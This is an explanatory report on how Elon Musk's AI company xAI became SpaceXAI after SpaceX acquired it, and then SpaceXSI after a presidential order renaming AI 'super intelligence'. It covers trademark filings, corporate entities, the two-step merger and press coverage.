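# The renaming of xAI as SpaceXAI after its merger with SpaceX

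## xAI, X, SpaceX and the names they have used

On 6 July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, announced on the social network X that it was now called SpaceXAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought it five months earlier. Since October 2026 the business has been called SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

"The AI unit" can stand for all three names when the date doesn't matter. xAI, X and SpaceX have each referred to more than one thing at once, such as a product and the group of companies around it, so a true statement about one may not apply to the other. This is harder to follow than the renamings, which are fairly simple.

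### The businesses

Musk launched SpaceX in 2002 with the goal of one day colonising Mars, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company builds Falcon rockets with reusable boosters, carries crews and cargo for NASA, and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, by SpaceX's count in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The document is partly a sales pitch, so SpaceX's favourable claims about itself deserve some caution. But a company can be sued over false statements in an S-1, and the filing is a better guide to who owns what than Musk's posts.

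SpaceX had no significant AI division until it bought xAI. In 2025, the segment that covers Starlink brought in $11.4 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion in revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtaken Starlink's, Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

xAI is much younger. Musk registered it in Nevada as X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023 and announced it to the public that July. He started it with 11 researchers, led by the chief engineer Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Musk wanted an AI that would be "maximally truth-seeking", and he presented this as an alternative to what he saw as politically correct models. At first xAI was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public good alongside the shareholders' profit. It had given up that status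 by May 2024. Investors put in $6 billion that month, at a valuation of $24 billion, and another $6 billion in December 2024, at $50 billion.

Its main product is Grok, which is the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. The first version came out in November 2023. People can use Grok inside X or in its own app, and businesses can connect their software to it for a fee. SpaceX estimated that about 550 million people used Grok or X in a month in early 2026, and that about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features.

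X is the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk bought it in October 2022 for $44 billion. Its roughly 350 million posts a day provide Grok with fresh text that other AI developers do not have, and its users provide an audience for Grok.

Colossus is the group of data centres where the AI unit trains and runs its models. The original site is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI brought the first cluster of chips online in an old factory in 122 days. The second, Colossus II, has buildings in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Together the sites supply about one gigawatt of computing power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic, a competing AI developer, access to the first Colossus, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026).

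### Trade names, companies and segments

A trade name is the name a business uses in public. It often differs from the name of the legal entity, which is the registered company that can own property, owe money, sign contracts and be sued. "SpaceX" is a trade name of Space Exploration Technologies Corp., a Texas corporation.

A business can change its trade name with a new logo and a post, without affecting its debts, contracts or lawsuits. Changes to the legal entity happen separately and can come earlier or later, as Twitter's history shows. In April 2023 Twitter, Inc. notified a court that it had merged into X Corp. and no longer existed, but the website kept the Twitter name and bird logo until July.

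X Corp. is a legal entity owned by the AI unit, which is itself a subsidiary of SpaceX. Ownership does not by itself make a parent company liable for its subsidiary. Someone who wins a judgment against X Corp. can ordinarily collect only from X Corp., unless the parent guaranteed the debt or did something wrong itself. It therefore matters which company signed a contract or ran a service, and the logo on the website may not show which one did.

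For most of 2025, the top company in Musk's AI business was X.AI Holdings Corp., a holding company (a parent that exists mainly to own other companies). It did not make Grok or X itself. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes it as the company that owned both the AI start-up and the social network.

In ordinary speech, "xAI" means the people who make Grok. In the glossary of its amended S-1, SpaceX uses the name for X.AI Holdings and all its subsidiaries, so the social network X counts as part of xAI. The glossary also records that the holding company changed from a corporation to a limited liability company (LLC) at the time of the SpaceX merger. "SpaceX" likewise has a broader meaning in the S-1, where it covers Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and everything it owns, including the AI unit.

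A reporting segment is a part of a company's accounts that managers draw up to show investors how a line of business is doing. SpaceX's S-1 listed three segments: Space, Connectivity and AI. The AI segment includes the data centres, Grok and X. A segment is not a company, so nobody can sue it or lend it money. It also need not match any one product. The AI segment's operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 is sometimes quoted as xAI's loss, which is fair only if "xAI" includes X, a social network with its own advertising revenue and costs.

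SpaceX reported AI revenue of $3.2 billion for 2025, although it did not own xAI that year. Musk controlled both companies, and when companies under common control combine, the buyer restates its past accounts as if they had always been together. SpaceX did this for both xAI and X, so the restated accounts are not a guide to when it owned either company.

In its filing for the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX also renamed the segment from Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) noted.

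Press reports tend to confuse these meanings. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) gives SpaceXAI as the new name of the "combined company", but the parent company, SpaceX, did not change its name, and the same article mentions that SpaceX kept a separate account on X for its rockets. About a month later, Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) referred more accurately to "the division previously known as xAI".

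### How xAI came to own X

For their first two years xAI and X were sister companies. Musk had registered X.AI Corp. and X Corp. in Nevada on the same day, and he controlled both, but neither owned the other. (The fondness for the letter is old: in 1999 he co-founded an online bank called X.com.)

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock deal, so X's owners received shares in the combined business and no cash. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) reported that X's valuation was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. X.AI Holdings Corp. became the parent of both companies. If its shares were divided in line with those valuations, X's investors received about 29% of the combined company and xAI's about 71%.

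The two prices had not been tested by bargaining between independent parties, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. Both companies were also private and did not have to disclose their finances, as Ortutay (2025) noted in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*. xAI's $80 billion valuation was 60% above the one in its funding round three months earlier. Outside evidence of X's value was mixed. The fund manager Fidelity had cut its estimate of its own X shares by 79% from the purchase price as of September 2024, yet in February 2025 Musk was reportedly in talks to raise money for X at a $44 billion valuation. Neither price looks absurd against these figures.

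X's investors, who had helped fund Musk's purchase of Twitter, had a clear reason to like the deal because it gave them a share of a fast-growing AI company. Bensinger made this point at the time in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, and added that the merger could make it easier to train Grok. The group also took on X's debt, along with its users and posts.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a larger deal that followed the same pattern, with Musk again on both sides and shares again used as payment. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article on the merger, puts the combined value of the two companies at $1.25 trillion. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* explains that the deal put the rockets, Starlink, Grok and X under one owner.

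### Timeline

| Date | What happened | Public name of the AI unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada | xAI |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X; X.AI Holdings Corp. becomes the parent of both | xAI |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires X.AI Holdings Corp. | xAI |
| 6 May 2026 | Musk says that xAI will stop being a separate company and announces the name SpaceXAI | xAI |
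| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX goes public | xAI |
| 6 July 2026 | xAI announces that it is now SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI; its account on X takes the new name on 10 October | SpaceXSI |

In May, Musk posted that xAI would dissolve as a standalone company, according to Tesla North. His post described a plan and doesn't show what had happened to the registered companies. Almost four weeks later, on 1 June, SpaceX's amended S-1 still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries.

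The share sale came before the July renaming. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated 3 June, covered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion in all. The shares were in Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Investors could not buy shares in xAI separately, so anyone who wanted a stake in Grok also had to invest in the rocket and satellite businesses.

President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" prompted Musk to make the October name change, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

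### What "xAI became SpaceXAI" can mean

Someone who says that xAI became SpaceXAI may have in mind the new brand, the new owner, a change to the registered company, or a new line in SpaceX's accounts. These did not all happen on the same day. They also raise different questions:

- What did the announcement of 6 July change besides a logo and an account name?
- Why did SpaceXAI last only three months as a name, and did the change to SpaceXSI reach the registered company as well as the brand?
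- What legal steps did SpaceX take to acquire xAI, and which company was left holding xAI's debts and contracts?
- What does a valuation of $1.25 trillion measure when one man controls both the buyer and the seller, and how does it compare with the price that public investors paid in June?
- What does the AI unit sell, who runs it, and can its income carry its spending? In the third quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure was $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue, on the figures that EconoTimes reported.
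- Why combine a rocket company with an AI company at all? Musk's stated reason is to put data centres in orbit, and SpaceX expects to begin launching satellites for this as early as 2028. xAI's need for money is the obvious rival explanation.
- Who now answers for what xAI did under its old name, in court and before regulators, and do the safety commitments that it made as xAI still bind anyone?

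## The change of name in July 2026

The AI unit was already using the name SpaceXAI two months before it announced the change. On 6 May 2026 the name appeared in a company announcement, in Musk's posts and in a trademark application. With the July post, which most articles treat as the renaming, the business adopted a matching account name and logo.

### The May announcements

SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), an announcement on the x.ai website, named SpaceXAI as the company that had agreed to let Anthropic use the first Colossus data centre. It did not explain the name or mention that it was new. Further down, it used "SpaceX" for the business that launches rockets and runs satellites.

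Musk posted that day that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and that what remained would be "the AI products from SpaceX", a phrase quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). In another post that week, which Tesla North reproduced, he wrote, without explaining the new name, that "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2".

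Outsiders were using the name "SpaceXAI" within days of the x.ai announcement. The announcement alone would be weak evidence of what the AI unit called itself in May, because companies can edit old web pages. *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), published by the market research firm IDC and dated 12 May, uses both names in a single paragraph, "SpaceXAI" for the company renting out the data centre and "xAI" for the in-house work on models.

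Not every report used the name SpaceXAI. On the evening of 6 May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) named SpaceX as the other party to the deal. This doesn't really conflict with reports that named SpaceXAI, because both are trade names.

For the next two months the business went by both names. On 12 May, six days after Musk's post, xAI updated its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, which were still an agreement with X.AI LLC ("xAI"). SpaceX's amended S-1 of 1 June also kept the old name. The share sale may have caused the delay, since changing the name during it would have meant revising documents that investors were already reading.

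### The post of 6 July

On Monday 6 July the AI unit's account on X posted a short video captioned only "We are now @SpaceXAI", and its handle changed to match. In the video the old xAI logo folds into a new one, which keeps the stylised X. it-daily's *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand* notes that the new design closely mirrors SpaceX's own.

Many reports of the change are dated 7 July, a day after it happened, mostly because of time zones. TechNews' *xAI 更名 SpaceXAI，馬斯克瞄準太空 AI 算力市場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, came out at 10:10 a.m. on 7 July in Taipei, when it was 10:10 p.m. on 6 July in New York, and its text gives the date as 6 July. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, last updated its article at 11:47 a.m. on 7 July, when it was still late evening on 6 July in California.

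Reports also differ on whether the website changed at the same time. The Free Press Journal reported that the site did not yet have the new logo, while Engadget found both the new name and logo there. The AI unit probably updated the site between the two reports. Both outlets reported that the new brand did not yet appear in official filings.

### The trademark application

On 6 May, the day of Musk's post, SpaceX applied to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to register SPACEXAI as a trademark (serial number 99808187). USPTO (2026) lists the owner as the parent company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., rather than X.AI LLC or any other company in the AI unit. If the office registers the name, the AI unit will be using a trademark that belongs to its parent.

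The application is for the word in plain characters, so it covers SPACEXAI in any typeface but does not claim the design of the July logo. It extends to eight classes of goods and services, and the list is very broad:

- chatbots, large language models, and software that writes code or generates images and video
- satellite receivers, antennas and internet access
- launching other people's payloads into space
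- cloud storage, cloud computing and AI research
- social networking, advertising and payments

Some of this list looks reused, since the lines about aerial surveying by satellite and monitoring the atmosphere also appear, almost word for word, with an older SPACEX application in Docket Alarm, a database of legal filings. Applicants commonly claim more than they sell, so a long list is poor evidence of a product plan.

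Some coverage presented the application as a move into orbital computing, meaning AI chips on satellites. *SpaceX Files 'SpaceXAI' Trademark for Orbital Computing* (2026), a blog post from Basenor, a shop that sells Tesla accessories, described two applications, both filed on 7 May. It said that one covered "satellite-based data center services and orbital computing infrastructure", and that the other covered satellite positioning, internet access, cloud storage and social networking. The second description fits application 99808187 well, apart from the date, but that application does not contain the orbital wording. A separate application may exist, but Basenor's post is weak evidence for it.

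The omission probably matters little. The application lists cloud computing for data processing and storage without specifying where the computers must be, so it might well cover a service that ran on satellites.

On 22 June the AI unit, X.AI LLC, applied to register a different name, STARMIND, for goods that include computer hardware for "orbital computing, and data center applications". The application claims an earlier priority date based on six filings in Jamaica (USPTO, 2026). Five of them date from 22 December 2025, about six weeks before SpaceX bought xAI. So somebody had chosen the name before the merger, but the dates don't show that the plan for orbital hardware was equally old.

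On 1 August 2026 the SPACEXAI application was still waiting for an examiner, which is normal for an application less than three months old. The office had confirmed only that the application met the minimum filing requirements.

What SpaceX had at that point was a place in the queue. In the United States a business acquires trademark rights mainly by selling things under a name, and registration strengthens those rights. SpaceX filed as a company that intended to use SPACEXAI but had not yet done so. From there the process has several steps:

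1. An examining attorney checks the name against existing trademarks and can refuse it.
2. If the attorney approves it, the office publishes the name, and anyone who expects to suffer from the registration has 30 days to oppose it or ask for more time.
3. If no opposition succeeds, the office issues a notice of allowance.
4. The applicant then files a statement of use, with evidence that it sells the listed goods and services under the name. Only after accepting this does the office register the trademark.

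If SpaceX completes all four steps, its rights will generally count nationwide from 6 May 2026, ahead of anyone who started using a similar name later. This is a good reason to file on the day of Musk's post, since anyone who read it could have applied for the name the next morning. Until registration, though, the application gives SpaceX no exclusive right to the name.

Some applications fail at the later steps. Docket Alarm lists an earlier application for SPACEX that lapsed because nobody filed a statement of use or requested an extension in time. SpaceX has also used the opposition step against others. In its *Notice of Opposition* to Gursatya Wholesale LLC's application for "SPACE X", SpaceX argued that the registration would damage it and cited more than 15 years of using its own name for rockets and spacecraft.

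SpaceX may never need to finish the process for SPACEXAI, because Musk said on 4 October that he would replace the name with SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026).

In August 2025 Ex Populus, a gaming and blockchain company, sued X.AI Corp. over the old name in a federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blockchain Gaming Company Says Musk’s X.AI Infringes Trademark* (2025), Ex Populus alleged that it had used "XAI" and applied to register it at least a month before Musk announced his company's name, and that X.AI had threatened to have its registration cancelled. The dispute would have been a reason to prefer a name based on SPACEX, which SpaceX has used for many years, but neither Musk's May posts nor the July announcement cited it as a reason.

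### What took the new name and what kept the old one

The best evidence for what kept its name comes from documents that the AI unit updated well after July. SpaceXSI updated its *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprise customers on 27 October, after the second renaming, so any name in them that goes back to xAI has survived two changes. SpaceXAI's page on GitHub, a website where developers publish code, provides evidence from between the two renamings, with activity up to 10 September.

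| Item | New name? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI unit's account on X | Yes, @SpaceXAI | Its post of 6 July |
| Logo | Yes | The video in the same post |
| Website | Yes for the name and logo, but the address is still x.ai | Engadget, July; SpaceXSI's consumer terms, 27 October |
| Grok | No | SpaceXSI's consumer terms, 27 October |
| Grokipedia, the AI unit's online encyclopaedia | No | SpaceXSI's consumer terms, 27 October |
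| X, the social network | No | SpaceXSI's consumer terms, 27 October |
| SpaceX's own account on X | No, it stayed separate | Engadget, July |
| Code repositories on GitHub | Yes for the display name, "SpaceXAI Org", but the address is still xai-org | SpaceXAI's GitHub page, September |
| Developer documents | Yes in the text, but the address is still docs.x.ai | SpaceXSI's business terms, 27 October |

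The AI unit changed its handle on X and the labels that people read, but kept the addresses and package names that software depends on. A customer's program may refer to a web address or code package by its exact name, and can stop working if that name changes. The sample code in SpaceXAI's developer documents still loads a package called "xai", although the text around it now uses the new name for the API. Customers who want help with a payment still write to an x.ai email address.

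The AI unit's GitHub page uses both names. It describes the coding assistant Grok Build as SpaceXAI's, but still calls the plugin marketplace the "Official xAI plugin marketplace" and says the Python toolkit is for "the xAI API". The unit seems not to have updated these older entries. It published Grok Build's code in mid-July, just after the renaming, which probably explains why that description uses the newer name.

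Grok kept its name, which is the one most customers know. The Free Press Journal reported that Grok would now "operate under the SpaceXAI name", which is right only in the sense that the company behind Grok had a new name.

X is a similar case. Engadget placed the social network "under the SpaceXAI brand" because xAI had bought it in 2025. That fairly describes the ownership, but X kept its own name and terms of service. Even after the renaming, those terms also apply to anyone who uses Grok inside X, while users of the separate Grok app accept the AI unit's terms.

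### How the press received the change

Gizmodo (2026) mocked the logo but welcomed the name. Its writer found the video embarrassing and complained that readers now had to squint to see the "AI" in the new design. He was "elated" to be rid of a company name that began with a lowercase letter, and called the change "a massive win for clarity" because people would no longer have to explain that SpaceX owned the maker of Grok.

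He was right that the new name shows the link to SpaceX, which "xAI" did not. But the name is so close to the parent's that people can easily confuse the two companies, as Engadget did.

Journalists and developers switched to the new name at different times. In mid-July a researcher found that Grok Build was sending customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), published on 14 July, used the new name throughout. A day later the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about the same incident in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* and called the company xAI, while quoting a statement in which Musk called it SpaceXAI. Anyone searching for coverage of the AI unit from that summer needs to try both names.

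Several reports described the renaming as the end of xAI. TechNews wrote that xAI had passed into history. Glitchwire published *xAI is dead long live SpaceXAI* before the share sale, though the article itself said that what changed was "the name on the letterhead". it-daily reported more narrowly that SpaceX had "retired the xAI brand".

The claim that "xAI no longer exists" is roughly true of the brand. After 6 July the AI unit stopped presenting itself to the public as xAI, and the name survived mostly in web addresses, code and outdated descriptions. The claim is false of the business, which went on offering Grok from the same website, and it was premature at best as a statement about the registered company. X.AI LLC applied for the STARMIND trademark in June, nearly seven weeks after Musk said that xAI would be dissolved, which it could not have done if it had already ceased to exist.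 The trademark office still listed it as the owner on 25 August, but that is weaker evidence because the office relies on owners to report a change of name.

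## The second change of name, to SpaceXSI, in October 2026

The AI unit's account on X carried the name SpaceXAI for 96 days, from 6 July to 10 October 2026. Musk decided to replace the name days after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not apply to private companies.

### The executive order of 29 September

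Trump pitched the new term in a speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He later asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The poll offered only those two options, so it doesn't show that his followers wanted to drop "artificial intelligence".

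Trump signed the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, about a week after the speech. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The opening of this one cites his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", without naming a particular statute. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives its number as 14434.

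Agencies must now use "super intelligence", or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the requirement applies only as far as the law allows. That limit matters because many federal statutes contain the words "artificial intelligence", and only Congress can amend them.

The order gives no new definition of SI. According to Stanciuc, the term means whatever US law already defines as AI. The statute covers, roughly, any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. A bank's fraud filter would probably qualify, so "super intelligence" in federal usage does not imply unusual intelligence.

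Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline fell on 28 November.

Agencies have been slow to adopt the new vocabulary. In October the government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, had an "SI GOV" logo but still listed "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge" among its initiatives. A newer federal site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls the same programmes "SI Education" and the "Presidential SI Challenge". It also applies the term to older policies, listing Trump's July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack".

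Trump had called anyone who did not use the new term "the enemy", but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December.

### Whether SpaceX had to follow it

SpaceX did not have to follow the order. An executive order binds federal agencies and officials. It can affect a company indirectly, for example if a statute lets the president regulate that company or an agency adds a condition to a contract, but this order is about the government's own vocabulary. SpaceX works for NASA, so it may well receive letters and new contracts that say "SI", but that doesn't oblige it to rename a subsidiary. OpenAI still has "AI" in its name.

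Some of the coverage makes the change sound more like obedience than it was. In Chu's headline, Musk rebrands the AI unit after a "Trump directive". Frank (2026), in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, instead attributes the change to a request from Trump that technology companies adopt the term, and a company can decline such a request.

However, Musk was one of six technology executives whose signatures appeared with Trump's on two pages that Trump posted on the day of the order. Stanciuc treated these pages as part of the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported a separate accord among the executives, which is more plausible, since presidents sign executive orders alone. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) repeats a description of the accord as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation.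 A court would not enforce a pact that binds only morally, so even if it had included a promise to use the new words, Musk could have ignored the promise without legal penalty.

Musk had a commercial reason to please Trump, because the federal government both buys and licenses SpaceX's launches. That this motivated him is only a guess, since in his own posts he simply called the new term better.

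### From Musk's post to a new company name

On Sunday 4 October Musk posted "No more AI", followed by "SI" and "It's better". A user then asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI*, and Musk replied: "Yes, we will make that change". The rest took a little over three weeks:

- **4 October:** SpaceXAI LLC, a company within the AI unit, applied to register SPACEXSI as a US trademark.
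- **10 October:** The AI unit's account on X took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence and the handle @SpaceXSI.
- **By 13 October:** The website used the SpaceXSI name and SpaceX's standard logo.
- **27 October:** The AI unit updated its terms of service, which now name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as the company that customers deal with.

The exchange on X suggests that a stranger's question prompted the name, and it may have. Anyone can file a trademark application online on a Sunday, so the filing is equally consistent with Musk choosing the name that day or earlier.

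The parent company filed the SPACEXAI application in May, but the SPACEXSI application has a different owner. If the trademark office registers both, two companies in the same group will each own one of the names. This hardly matters while SpaceX owns the AI unit, but lawyers would have to resolve the split ownership if SpaceX ever sold the unit. The SPACEXSI application also has a later filing date, so someone who began using a similar name in the summer of 2026 would have priority over SPACEXSI but not over SPACEXAI.

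The change from "AI" to "SI" probably does little to strengthen the trademark, because the distinctive part of either name is "SPACEX". Trademark law gives weak protection to words that merely describe a product. "AI" is such a word, and "SI" may become one if the government's usage catches on.

In October the AI unit replaced its July logo with SpaceX's own, which tied it to its parent more closely than the name did. Visitors to its website therefore have to read the text to tell which of the two companies they are dealing with.

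The registered company's name also changed. SpaceXSI's consumer terms describe SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas, and its enterprise terms give the same legal name. Both documents come from the company rather than Nevada's register, but a company has good reason to name itself correctly in a contract that it may want to enforce. So by 27 October, at most 23 days after Musk's reply, "SpaceXSI" was both a brand and a short form of a legal entity's name.

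### What "super intelligence" means in the name

Researchers have long used "superintelligence", usually written as one word, for something that may not exist yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not meet this definition.

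This is still the usual meaning among people who work on AI. Giella writes that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and quotes an AI executive, Guy Zidkia, who defines it as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field". She also reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. In the federal vocabulary, a super intelligence is any AI system, so his warning would make no sense because millions of people already use one.

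SpaceXSI's name could have either meaning, but most of the evidence supports the federal one. The company writes "Super Intelligence" as two words, as Trump's order does. Musk offered "SI" as a replacement for the term "AI" and did not announce a new model or breakthrough with it. SpaceX's renamed Super Intelligence segment also includes advertising on X, which is not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

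The terms of service describe the company's work more modestly than its new name does. In the consumer version, SpaceXSI says it is "working on building artificial intelligence to accelerate human scientific discovery". The edit that added the new name left "artificial intelligence" in place there and in several other passages. The company also warns customers that Grok may produce "hallucinations", meaning confident falsehoods, and that they should not rely on its output as the truth. These warnings alone would prove little, because a cautious lawyer would insist on them for almost any AI product.

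The name may also state an ambition, although a change of vocabulary is the simpler explanation because Musk adopted the name within a week of Trump's order. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already named his start-up Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after the thing he hoped to build, and Meta had set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Musk may well like the suggestion of superintelligence, since he has often predicted that AI will soon be smarter than any human.

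Customers who have never heard of the order could take this as a claim that Grok already outperforms people in nearly every field, although it is not one. The company benefits from the flattering association whether or not it intended one.

### Support and criticism

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objects, in Stanciuc's summary, that "artificial intelligence" undersells the technology by implying tools that merely copy human thinking. The objection has some historical basis. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal described machines simulating intelligence. But "artificial" ordinarily just means that people made the thing, as with an artificial heart, which pumps real blood.

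Trump discussed the subject again on 4 December and called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term", according to Giella. He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". His claim about accuracy is hard to reconcile with the order's definition, which covers fraud filters as well as the best systems. "Super" may be a fair description of the latter at the tasks they do best, but it doesn't suit a fraud filter.

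Stanciuc mocked the order by grouping it with Trump's renaming of a gulf and a lake, and described it as "Same technology, same legal definition, but two new letters". This seems legally accurate. If the definition is unchanged, the order cannot have corrected a mistake about what the technology is. Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, also noted that not everyone saw a need for a new name.

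Politico's report, quoted by Political Wire, suggests that Trump had a political motive for trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". A more attractive name might weaken those calls, but it could also backfire, because people worried about losing control of AI have used the word "superintelligence" for years.

A more practical objection is that the new usage blurs a useful distinction. Anyone who wants to write a rule for systems that outperform humans in every area now has to explain that they don't mean AI in general. SpaceXSI's name adds slightly to this problem. It also means people who follow the company have had to learn three names for it in one year.

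### The names in use in December 2026

The company uses SpaceXSI in public and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC in contracts. It now has a matching web address, spacexsi.com, although some older addresses are still in use.

Journalists have been less consistent. TechCrunch had used SpaceXSI in a headline by 13 October. Reuters, reporting Musk's decision, called the business SpaceX's "AI unit", a description that does not depend on its current name.

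Courts use parties' legal names and generally keep the name a case began with unless someone asks for a change. The Ex Populus trademark case should therefore appear in the court's records under X.AI Corp. A customer who sued today over the consumer terms would name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as the defendant.

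## How SpaceX acquired xAI and what became of the legal company

SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., the company at the top of Musk's AI business, through two mergers on 2 February 2026, five months before the AI unit unveiled its July logo. The second merger ended X.AI Holdings Corp., and a new company with almost the same name took its place. The old company's subsidiaries, which ran Grok and X and had done most of the group's borrowing, took no part in either merger.

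### The two mergers

In a triangular merger, the buyer sets up a new subsidiary to merge with the target, and so owns the target's business in a separate company.

SpaceX set up two such subsidiaries, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. Both date from 21 January 2026 in Nevada's records, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Likely to Merge with Elon Musk’s Tesla or xAI*. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated Saturday 31 January, sets out the steps for the following Monday:

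1. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merges into X.AI Holdings Corp. and disappears. X.AI Holdings Corp. survives with SpaceX as its only shareholder, and its former shareholders receive SpaceX shares.
2. X.AI Holdings Corp. merges into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the K2 company survives and X.AI Holdings Corp. disappears.
3. K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC takes the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

The companies had to file both mergers with Nevada's secretary of state, the second immediately after the first, so X.AI Holdings Corp. was probably a SpaceX subsidiary for only a few minutes.

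The deal needed approval from holders of a majority of the votes at each company, and from holders of a majority of the votes attached to xAI's preferred stock, the type of share that start-ups usually sell to investors. xAI's board, which recommended the deal, had one director. Under Nevada law, xAI shareholders who had not consented could turn down the SpaceX shares and demand the fair value of their xAI shares in cash. People who worked for xAI could also choose cash, at $75.46 a share, for most vested shares.

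xAI promised SpaceX very little about the state of its business. Its formal assurances in the agreement cover its legal existence, its share count and its authority to sign. A buyer dealing with a stranger would normally also ask about debts, lawsuits, taxes and intellectual property. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX may have felt that it knew enough already. But the assurances lapsed once the deal closed, which leaves SpaceX with little recourse against xAI's former shareholders if the business turns out to have worse problems than it expected.

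### What kind of merger it was

SpaceX did not publish the agreement until months later, so in February outsiders had to work out the structure from leaks and state records. Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, published three days after the deal closed, cited unnamed people familiar with the deal who described a two-step merger through two intermediary companies in Nevada, with xAI remaining as a wholly owned subsidiary. The agreement later confirmed this account, apart from one simplification. xAI's business remained, but its holding company did not.

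Before the agreement was public, TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* compared three structures that could have made the deal tax-free for shareholders:

| Possible structure | What happens to X.AI Holdings Corp. | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of shares | It survives under SpaceX | SpaceX can pay only in voting shares |
| One triangular merger | It survives under SpaceX | It must keep nearly all its property, and SpaceX must use voting shares to buy control of at least 80% |
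| Two mergers that count as one for tax | It ends, and an LLC survives under SpaceX | Few, since up to 60% of the price can be in cash or other property |

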